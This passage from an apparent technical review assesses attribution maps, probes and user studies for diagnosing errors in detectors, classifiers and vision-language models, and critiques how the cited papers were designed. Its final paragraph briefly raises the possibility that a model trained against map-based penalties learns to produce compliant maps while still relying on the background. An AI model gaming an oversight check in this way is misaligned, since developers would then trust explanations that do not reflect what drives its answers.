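| "cat" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A score of zero is right for "of" but wrong for "cat", because a single patch raised the probability of "cat" from 0.05 to 0.9. The published formula takes the lowest value only from steps with at least one visible patch. Including the blank image would raise the score for "cat" to 3.4.

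Even a correct influence score would not measure whether a word is true. If a model writes "snowboard" because the image shows a surfboard, the image has strongly influenced a wrong word.

### When "no" is a word

When a detector draws a box around nothing, the correct output is no box, which has no score for an attribution method to track. A yes/no question avoids this problem because "no" is a token with its own probability. Chen and colleagues used such questions to study errors on RePOPE, a version of the POPE benchmark with corrected labels. When a model gave the wrong answer, they computed the attribution map for the correct one, which was "no" if the object was absent and "yes" if it was present. This requires knowing beforehand that the model's answer is wrong.

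The test then hid the image patches that counted most against the right answer until the model gave that answer. For each of three models, EAGLE corrected slightly more than twice as many errors as the best older method while hiding at most 10% of the patches. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard, and the map traced the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, but found it once the head of the fork was hidden. The test counts missed objects like the spoon as hallucinations too.

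The surfboard is a plausible cause of the error, but a corrected answer alone is weak evidence for it. If the photograph contains no snowboard, "no" is still the right answer when any part of the photograph, or all of it, is hidden. A model that tends to answer "no" when details are missing would therefore give the right answer wherever the hidden patches were. The 10% limit makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

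As with the region search on Grounding DINO, the comparison lacks a random baseline. Another useful control would be to hide the surfboard and ask about something that is still visible, such as the person holding it. If only the answer about the snowboard changes, the surfboard probably caused the error.

### Do diffuse maps reveal hallucinations?

Measurements in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) are evidence against a suggestion in the paper's own appendix that diffuse maps could be used to detect hallucinations. We might expect a hallucinated word's map to be spread thinly over the image because the word has no real object behind it.

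vStream maps the image regions that influence each step of a vision-language model's reasoning as the model writes it out. It uses a small linear model trained to predict how much the probability of the text drops when the vision-language model's access to certain regions is blocked. The linear model makes these predictions from attention weights, which require no extra computation to obtain. Its predictions explained 65% of the variation in the measured drops, and a map for ten tokens took about 0.02 seconds, compared with two to three seconds for most other methods.

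On 3,000 examples from POPE, they measured how concentrated the maps were:

| Outcome | Average concentration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.209 | 0.054 |
| Wrong answer, classed as a reasoning failure | 0.196 | 0.058 |
| Wrong answer about an absent object | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Maps of hallucinations were slightly more concentrated than maps of correct answers. Kang and colleagues describe this as fixation on a single wrong object and report that the pattern extends to captions. But if the values are roughly normally distributed, a random hallucination has a more concentrated map than a random correct answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

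How the maps changed during the reasoning was a somewhat better clue. When the model was heading for a wrong answer, its maps moved between regions more. A measure of this wandering, taken after 30% of the reasoning, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. (AUROC here is the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success.)

Some of the wandering in the maps may come from poor estimates by vStream. Kang and colleagues trained it only on examples with right answers, and when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, its predictions became less accurate about 20% of the way through. Blocking the regions directly in a sample of wrong answers would show whether the model's real dependence on them also wandered.

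#### Maps that avoid the background

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Model Where to Look*, measured something related in three steps:

1. At each position in the image, they read off the probability that the model's output layer gives to the object's name (or its first token). They scaled these values to add up to 1, which gives a map of the word.
2. They scored how much recognizable content each position holds and marked those above the average.
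3. They added up the map's weight at the marked positions and called the sum the Informative Coefficient.

A coefficient of 0.64 means that 64% of the map's weight lies on content-rich parts of the image. These are the averages on questions about whether an object is present:

| Object | Model's answer | Informative Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Either | 0.64 |
| Absent | Either | 0.42 |
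| Absent | "Yes" (false positive) | 0.57 |
| Absent | "No" (correct rejection) | 0.41 |

When the object was absent, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.414 with a false "yes", measured on equal numbers of false positives and correct rejections. Assuming normal distributions again, we calculate that a random false positive would have a higher coefficient than a random correct rejection about 74% of the time.

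That comparison has little practical use, because we already know from the model's answer which group a case belongs to. We need to know whether a "yes" is true. For that, the relevant averages are 0.64 and 0.57, and if the spread is similar, they would separate a true "yes" from a false one only about 61% of the time. The real figure may be slightly higher, since the 0.64 includes present objects that the model missed. As with the laser-scanner detector, the maps of false positives look much like maps of real objects.

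The coefficient also doesn't measure diffuseness. A map concentrated on a single patch of sky scores close to 0, while a perfectly even map scores the share of the image that is above average. If that share is about 0.42, the maps of absent objects may be even. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret them as pointing to the background.

It shows where the model's internal features resemble the word, not what the answer depended on, so it isn't an attribution map either. Zhao and colleagues tested whether these locations matter by steering the model's attention toward them. On the hardest version of POPE, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 71.9% to 77.0% but barely changed that of the newer Qwen2.5-VL (84.8% to 84.9%). Attention to the wrong places therefore probably contributed to some of the older model's errors.

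### Wrong attributes and wrong labels

A common explanation for hallucinations is that learned expectations about language override the image. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tested this for attributes with questions such as "Is the jacket leather?". They put 3,597 questions whose labelled answer was "no" to each of three models and compared two numbers:

- The visual signal is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" when the model sees the image.
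- The language prior is the same difference when it sees a plain gray square.

They concluded that the visual signal strongly predicts errors, while the language prior hardly does. The first half of this conclusion is true by definition, because they count an answer as a hallucination when "yes" scores at least as high as "no", which is the same as a visual signal of zero or more. The signal therefore separates errors from correct answers perfectly, whatever caused the errors.

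The published correlations confirm this. When a number separates two groups perfectly, its rank correlation with group membership is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of errors. We can calculate p from the published error rates:

| Model | Share of wrong answers | Correlation if separation is perfect | Published, visual signal | Published, language prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.5% | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.177 |
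| InternVL3.5-4B | 26.0% | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.066 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.7% | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.066 |

The result for the language prior is more informative, because its correlation would have been much higher if the models had been biased toward "yes" on the questions they got wrong, regardless of the image. But a gray square can't reveal learned associations that depend on what the image shows. A model that recognizes a motorcycle rally may be more likely to report leather jackets, and this effect would count as part of the visual signal.

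The prior also seems to matter more for colors than for materials. Across 49 color words, the average prior correlated at 0.42 with the rate of false "yes" answers, compared with 0.03 for materials. Subtracting a multiple of the prior from Qwen's score lowered its false "yes" rate for colors from 33.8% to 22.2% but left its rate for materials unchanged. Zhang and colleagues describe the subtraction as moving a badly placed threshold, but we would also expect these results if the prior helped cause the false "yes" answers.

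#### Eighteen metallic objects

Some of the answers counted as errors were probably correct. For "steel", Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "yes" 20 times when the label was "no", an error rate of 45.5%. Zhang and colleagues looked at the images and found that 18 of the 20 objects were visibly metallic. Counting those 18 answers as correct lowers the error rate to 4.5%.

The percentages imply 44 questions, so the lower figure is 2 out of 44. If we also remove the 18 doubtful cases from the total, it is 2 out of 26, or 7.7%. Both figures assume that a metallic object counts as steel, although some may have been aluminum.

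Checking the labels did not change the rate for rubber (44.4%), paper (41.9%) or leather (26.0%), and lowered it only from 32.5% to 27.5% for ceramic. Bad labels therefore explain most of the apparent problem with "steel" but not the problem with materials in general.

The doubtful labels also affect the proposed repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model for each of six materials, and the one for "steel" reduced the error rate to 22.7%, or 10 out of 44. It must have changed at least ten answers from "yes" to "no", and at most two of those answers can have still counted as errors after the check. In at least eight cases, the add-on therefore made the model answer that a visibly metallic object was not steel.

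#### Where the evidence gets lost

To find where material judgments fail, Zhang and colleagues also applied Qwen's output layer to each of its 36 intermediate layers and divided the average yes-minus-no difference for a word by its standard deviation. For words such as "rubber", this ratio fell from about 35 near layer 17 to below 0.9 at the end. They concluded that late layers corrupt the visual evidence.

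However, a high ratio does not show that a layer contains such evidence. A layer that gave nearly the same difference for every image would have a very large ratio, even though that difference could not be used to distinguish rubber from anything else.

A better test used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. A probe trained on the correct labels at layer 28 lowered the rate of false "yes" answers by 10.8 percentage points but raised the rate of false "no" answers by 5.6 points. This suggests that some information about the material was present at that layer but did not reach the answer. The result does not show why the later layers failed to use that information.

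### Failing to see or failing to know

Some wrong statements about an image are wrong because the model doesn't know a fact. To answer "What area is this insect native to?", it has to recognize the insect and know where it lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted such errors by asking further questions:

1. Does the model recognize the subject? It must answer "yes" to the true name and "no" to three other names.
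2. If it does, does it answer the original question correctly?
3. If not, does it answer correctly once the question includes the name? If so, the label is "unrecallable fact". Otherwise, it is "unknown fact".

The analysis covered four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and about 7,000 questions about animals, plants, celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. "Unknown fact" was usually the most common failure, occurring on 51–64% of the questions about species and about 37% of the others. The models failed at recognition on between 6% and 26% of the questions.

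The recognition test may be too easy. It draws the three wrong names at random from the same broad group, so a model that can tell a moth from a beetle might pass without identifying the particular moth. If the model then gives the wrong native region, the scheme classes this as a factual error, although the model failed at recognition. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may represent the subject too coarsely, and they present their labels as practical categories, not as proven causes.

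They also trained probes to predict these outcomes from the model's internal state before it wrote anything. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. The chance score differs by row because it depends on how common each outcome is.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognizes the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
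| Whether recognition failed because of a degraded image or an unfamiliar subject | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model will answer correctly, given that it recognizes the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether a missing fact is unknown or unrecallable | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because the probe may mostly detect the blur, noise and compression that Vo and colleagues added to the degraded images until recognition failed. The score in the last row is barely above chance, so the probe could hardly distinguish the two kinds of factual failure using the internal state.

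As a practical test, they used the predicted failure to choose a remedy, such as repairing the image, naming the subject or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Much of this gain came from GPT-5, which carried out the remedies and sometimes supplied the missing fact, so the gain does not prove that the diagnoses were right. A comparison with choosing remedies at random, or with supplying a fact every time, would show how much the diagnoses added.

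### Two readings of where the box should go

Internal signals can also indicate that a box is on the wrong object. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection*, compare the box a model outputs with one they predict from its internal state just before it outputs the first coordinate. They fit the predictor to the model's own boxes, so they need no annotations. The warning score is 1 minus the IoU of the two boxes, so it is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they don't overlap.

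On three models, the predicted boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct box only 39–47% of the time, compared with 85–88% for the written boxes. The disagreement between the two is still informative. Cui and colleagues tested it with six models on 1,200 descriptions from RefCOCOg, which has longer descriptions than RefCOCO. They counted a box as being on the wrong object if its IoU with the correct box was below 0.1. Among wrong answers alone, the warning score separated these boxes from other errors with an AUROC of 0.726.

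They then combined it with a probe that predicts whether the model's box would change if they asked again. The table shows the share of errors found when a person reviews the fifth of the answers with the highest scores:

| Score used to choose answers for review | Boxes on the wrong object | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Probability of the written coordinates | 30.9% | not compared here |
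| Probe alone | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| Probe and disagreement between boxes | 60.7% | 52.4% |

Adding the disagreement changes which errors a reviewer finds more than it changes how many. This is useful for a robot that can tolerate a loose box around the right cup but can't tolerate choosing the wrong cup, even if the box fits it perfectly.

On wrong-object errors, the predicted box lay partway toward the correct object. This might mean that the model had not settled on either object, but it may just result from how the prediction was fitted. A linear prediction fitted to minimize squared error tends to land between the likely answers when the correct one is uncertain. The predicted box therefore isn't clear evidence of which object the model was originally going to select.

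Much of the signal also reflects the difficulty of the description. Cui and colleagues examined cases where, given the same image and description, one model boxed the right object and another boxed a wrong one. The disagreement score identified the model that had erred 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high score therefore often indicates a hard case, which is a good reason to check the answer but does not explain what went wrong.

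To explain the error behind such a warning, we would have to change the internal state and see how the box changes. If pushing the state toward the right person moved the written box to that person, and an equally large push in a random direction did not, we would have evidence that the state helped cause the error.

### Tracing an error to the training data

We need the training data to explain how a model came to associate surfboards with snowboards, because image regions and internal states don't show where the association came from. Training-example attribution estimates how the score for an output would change if a given example had been left out of training, and ranks the examples by that change. Retraining the model without the example would measure the change directly, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Practical methods therefore approximate the change, usually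 by comparing the gradients of the training example and the output.

The different kinds of evidence can all apply to the same mistake. Suppose a model describes a man with a surfboard as "a man in a jacket holding a snowboard". These findings are invented:

| What we examine | Possible finding | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of the image | The surfboard supports "snowboard" | Hide the surfboard, then an equal area elsewhere |
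| Earlier words | "Jacket" makes "snowboard" more likely | Change "jacket" and keep the image |
| Internal states | An early layer distinguishes the two boards, but the output doesn't | Change the state and see whether the word changes |
| Training examples | Several captions call a surfboard a snowboard | Retrain a small model without them, and another without random examples |

These findings are compatible with each other. The surfboard may support the wrong word because of the bad captions, and the word "jacket" may have added enough support for the model to choose it.

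An influential training example may be correctly labelled. A photograph of a snowboarder, for example, could raise the score for "snowboard" on this image, but it probably also helps the model recognize real snowboards. Before removing it, a developer would have to check how it affects right answers as well as wrong ones. A photograph of a surfboard captioned "snowboard" is a better candidate for removal, though correcting the caption would be better still.

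## Whether explanations of errors lead people to the fault

Many of the causes proposed so far, such as the dog's imagined tail, are plausible stories that a researcher found by looking at a map. Checking whether such explanations are right requires cases where the cause is already known. One approach is to build a fault into a model and check whether the map highlights it, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with the blue dot. Another is to give people the maps and measure whether they recognize or diagnose errors better than people without maps. A map that highlights a planted fault may still not help people, because they may overlook or misread what it highlights.

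### Scrambling the model

The most drastic way to introduce a fault is to destroy what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of them. A method that gives nearly the same map despite these changes can't explain what the model learned, so it is no use for debugging.

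Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps of a bird hardly changed as the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

The bird remained visible in the integrated gradients maps after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were soon unrelated to the original signs. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone looking at a map without signs could easily miss the change.

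The imagined tail explanation also came from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The group that proposed it later tested both methods on detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023). They randomized the weights of three detectors and scored the resulting maps by eye on six criteria, using 15 detections from COCO. A higher score means the map depended more on the weights.

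| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Typical problem after randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | None |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | Sharp edges remain |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 | Checkerboard pattern |

The results depended more on the detector than on the method, partly because guided backpropagation differs from a plain gradient only in networks that use ReLU, and EfficientDet-D0 does not. The map of the imagined tail was therefore close to a plain gradient map. This makes the tail less likely to be an artifact of guided backpropagation, but doesn't show that the tail caused the error.

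The paper's conclusions are less reliable than its scores. A method passes if it does well on any one of the six criteria, and every method did. The text therefore states that all the methods pass, but the captions state that Faster R-CNN fails, and the conclusion describes SSD's maps as insensitive to the weights. The paper also concludes that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, although the researchers ran the label test only on SSD, using sonar images of marine debris.

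#### What a pass proves

Passing either test shows that the map depends on the model's weights or training labels, but not that it highlights the right regions. A perfectly faithful map flipped left to right would still pass both tests. So would random noise generated anew for each map, because two samples of noise never match. This matters for missed objects because their D-RISE maps can be mostly noise.

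Some later papers infer too much when an explanation method passes the weight randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes a large change in the explanation after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) applies the test to the transformer detector DETR and makes the more modest claim that it checks whether the method is sensitive to the detector.

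A failure isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for a trained network differed clearly from its maps for a random one. When an image contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both highlight its edges. Scenes with several objects, the usual input for detectors, may therefore be a fairer test.

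### Four planted faults

No one would use a model whose weights have all been randomized. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also planted more realistic faults in image classifiers and tested about 15 attribution methods on them. They scored how alike two attribution maps looked, with 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

**Spurious background.** In the training images, every bird appeared in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained classifier could then tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the backgrounds. Most explanation methods revealed this. Compared with an ideal map that marked only the background, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

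A more lenient comparison gave 0.78 to 0.98, but it built the ideal map partly from the method's own map of the empty background. VarGrad scored highest on this comparison (0.98) but only 0.08 on the stricter one.

Researchers trained a model after swapping the labels of 10% of its training images. For each mislabelled image, they compared this model's explanation map with one from a model that had learned the correct label. The two maps looked alike, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so they would not have helped a developer find the wrong labels.

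**Altered weights.** Guided backpropagation and several related methods barely responded when the upper layers of a classifier became random, which confirmed the 2018 result.

To test unfamiliar inputs, researchers gave pictures of clothing to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. Integrated gradients produced maps that looked fairly similar to those from a classifier trained on clothing (similarity of 0.67 to 0.70), but the pixel rankings had a correlation of about zero. A viewer would see the outline of a shirt and could not tell from the map that the classifier had not been trained on clothing.

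#### What participants relied on

In a study in the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the model's predicted labels, and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale.

| Model | Median rating with gradient / SmoothGrad / integrated gradients | What participants mostly went by |
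|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 / 4 / 3 | Mixed reasons |
| Spurious background | 2 / 2 / 3 | The map highlighted an unexpected part |
| Mislabelled training images | 1 / 2 / 1 | Predicted labels |
| Randomized top layer | Rejected | Predicted labels |
| Breeds the model had not learned | Rejected | Predicted labels |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.)

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predicted labels. That fits the last three faults, where the labels were visibly wrong. With the spurious background, however, most participants cited the map, and two of the three median ratings were two points lower than for the sound model. Maps may therefore help when the labels look fine, but we can't tell how much they contributed without a comparison group that didn't see them.

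Participants also judged only whether the model was fit for sale, not what was wrong with it. Someone who sees a pug labelled "beagle" can reject the model without knowing the cause. The researchers add that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used cues that are harder to notice than a forest behind every dog. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs so that one class appeared with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if this switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal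 if it did so less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but they often did so for normal classifiers too. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that marked only the tag.

| Method | Dogs: relies on tag / normal | Hands: relies on tag / normal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.53 |
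| Integrated gradients | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.61 |

On the dog photographs, the gradient map highlighted the tag slightly more when the classifier didn't use it than when it did. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on it. Removing the tag and running the model again gives much better evidence.

When the images contained no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the classifier relied on one, since a map can't highlight an absent tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the suspected cue, for the class that goes with it, but someone must first suspect the cue. Starting from the model's errors might help, because a stray tag that causes errors will appear in many of the images the model gets wrong. The study did not test this. The maps also didn't reliably show that the classifier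 relied on the blurred background, even when the blur was present.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept named by the user affects a class.

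| What participants saw | Not warned: normal / faulty model | Warned: normal / faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

Only the warned participants who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model. The maps may have had a small effect, because people who saw them rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions did not. But they still gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, which might not stop a company from releasing it. The influential training images seem to have made people more cautious about both models, which does not help to identify the faulty one.

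### Wrong predictions that look convincing

These participants rated whole models. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) instead asked people to judge single predictions, many of them wrong, in 19 studies with 50 online participants each.

In one task, people judged whether a model's prediction was right from a photograph and an explanation of the prediction, without seeing the class name. With Grad-CAM maps of bird species, they believed 72% of the right predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 71% and 55%. Across the study's four explanation methods, people believed 54% to 67% of wrong predictions.

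Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions, but they had no group without explanations, since people who saw neither a class name nor a map would have had nothing to judge. Participants may simply have tended to say yes. The results show that people could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones by their maps, but they don't show that the maps increased trust.

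In another task, people saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the correct class. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing (25%).

They did better when asked which class the classifier had chosen, answering correctly for 54% of its errors. The maps therefore conveyed something about the classifier's choice, but this does little to help people find the right answer. If a classifier finds more evidence for the wrong class, faithful maps will make that class look more convincing.

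Two of the four methods compare parts of the photograph with stored patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the HIVE studies treated such methods unfairly, for example by hiding the values that show how strongly each patch matched. The objection doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

#### With and without maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a group without maps. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Half of the unaltered photographs had wrong labels. Some participants also saw one of these aids:

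- A Grad-CAM map.
- A map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the image that keeps the class score high, much as region search does.
- A map of the most conspicuous object, made without using the classifier at all.
- Three similar training images from the predicted class.

We can calculate how many right and wrong labels each group accepted:

| Aid | ImageNet: right / wrong labels accepted | Dog breeds: right / wrong labels accepted |
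|---|---|---|
| None | 86% / 39% | 75% / 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 89% / 41% | 78% / 61% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87% / 40% | 79% / 68% |
| Conspicuous object | 84% / 40% | 71% / 54% |
| Similar training images | 89% / 37% | 80% / 67% |

The attribution maps made almost no difference to how many wrong labels people accepted on ImageNet. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance of wrong labels by 9 percentage points (from 58.3% to 67.5%) and of right labels by only 4. Nguyen and colleagues point out that heatmaps often highlight a broad part of the dog's body rather than the feature that distinguishes one breed from another. People did best with the confidence score alone on dog photographs altered to fool the classifier.

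Nguyen and colleagues had deliberately included many hard images, so they also estimated how people would do on an ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs. With confidence scores alone, people would decide correctly 84.8% of the time, and maps raised this by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Even the map made without the classifier improved accuracy, so the improvement did not require any information about how the classifier worked. Much of it probably came from easy photographs with correct labels, which people accepted more often when they saw a map.

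Experts may read maps better than lay people, but the evidence is thin. Five machine learning researchers who were shown Grad-CAM maps made the correct decision 68% of the time, and six who were shown similar training images did so 77% of the time. There was no comparison group of experts working without an aid.

Both research groups also checked whether people made better decisions when the maps located the object more accurately. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship, and Nguyen and colleagues report correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. A method can therefore score higher on the pointing game without becoming more useful to people.

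### Few tests with detectors

Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers that are several years old. Comparable studies of detectors and grounding models appear to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026, and the closest ones address different questions.

*Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) comes close to testing whether explanations lead people to the fault. Participants used an augmented-reality app to look for weaknesses in object detectors, such as one meant to find a television remote on a cluttered desk. This first study was exploratory and relied on interviews and participants thinking aloud. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people judged image sequences in which a system had missed people or highlighted things such as safety vests. The results show how people judge a detector's errors, but not whether maps help to explain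 them. In the study of repaired maps in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, the 200 participants had to name the object behind a map, not diagnose an error.

The detector with the planted blue dot would suit a proper test. Half of the participants would see only its false boxes, and the other half would also see the maps. All participants would say which change to the image should make each box disappear, and the researchers could then make that change and rerun the detector.

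### Warnings without a human reader

Attribution maps might be more useful if nobody had to interpret them. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three driving models that plan the car's path from the images of six cameras. They adapted region search to find which parts of the images were needed to reproduce the planned path. The method needs no annotations because its target is the path the model itself predicted.

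They then reduced each map to three numbers: how evenly its weight was spread over all the pixels, how widely the weight was spread within each camera's view, and how unequally it was divided among the cameras. They reasoned that a plan based on a small part of the scene would be fragile.

They fitted a simple statistical model to these numbers and tested it on new scenes. It predicted whether the planned path would run into an obstacle with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. A model based on the number and arrangement of objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.61. They also flagged the tenth of cases with the highest predicted path error. These included 40–42% of the tenth with the highest actual error, compared with 10% by chance, so about six in ten flags were false alarms.

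The "collisions" were overlaps between a planned path and an obstacle in recorded scenes, not crashes. This kind of warning also does not identify the fault. A concentrated map may be appropriate, for example when a pedestrian is directly ahead.

Yang and colleagues also found that random masking gave weaker warnings than region search (0.64 to 0.73, against 0.77, when fitted and tested on the same scenes). This suggests that better maps give better warnings. But region search took about 3 to 21 minutes per case, depending on the driving model, which is far too slow for a moving car. It could still help a developer choose which recorded drives to review. It could be compared with a warning that takes less computation, such as how much the planned path changes when we add slight noise to the images.

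### Repairs through training

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses region search to change the model itself. A person marks the part of each training image that should matter, for example with a box around the object. During training, the method ranks the regions that the model's prediction depends on and adds a penalty if the highest-ranked one lies outside the marked area. A separate term penalizes lower-ranked regions outside it. Regions inside the area are not penalized, so the model can rely on any of them. The method applies to image classifiers and to an agent that operates graphical interfaces.

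This partly addresses the problem of unsuspected cues. Someone who marks the hand in an X-ray doesn't need to know that a tag in the corner is misleading, because the penalty covers everything outside the hand. The penalty can't remove a misleading cue inside the marked area, such as a texture on the object. It may also discourage the use of helpful context, such as the faucet that helps a detector find a sink.

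The penalty's usefulness also depends on how accurately the maps show what the model relies on. A model could learn to produce maps that stay inside the marked area while its answers still depend on the background. To check a repair without relying on the maps, we would change the background in new images and see whether the model makes fewer errors than before.
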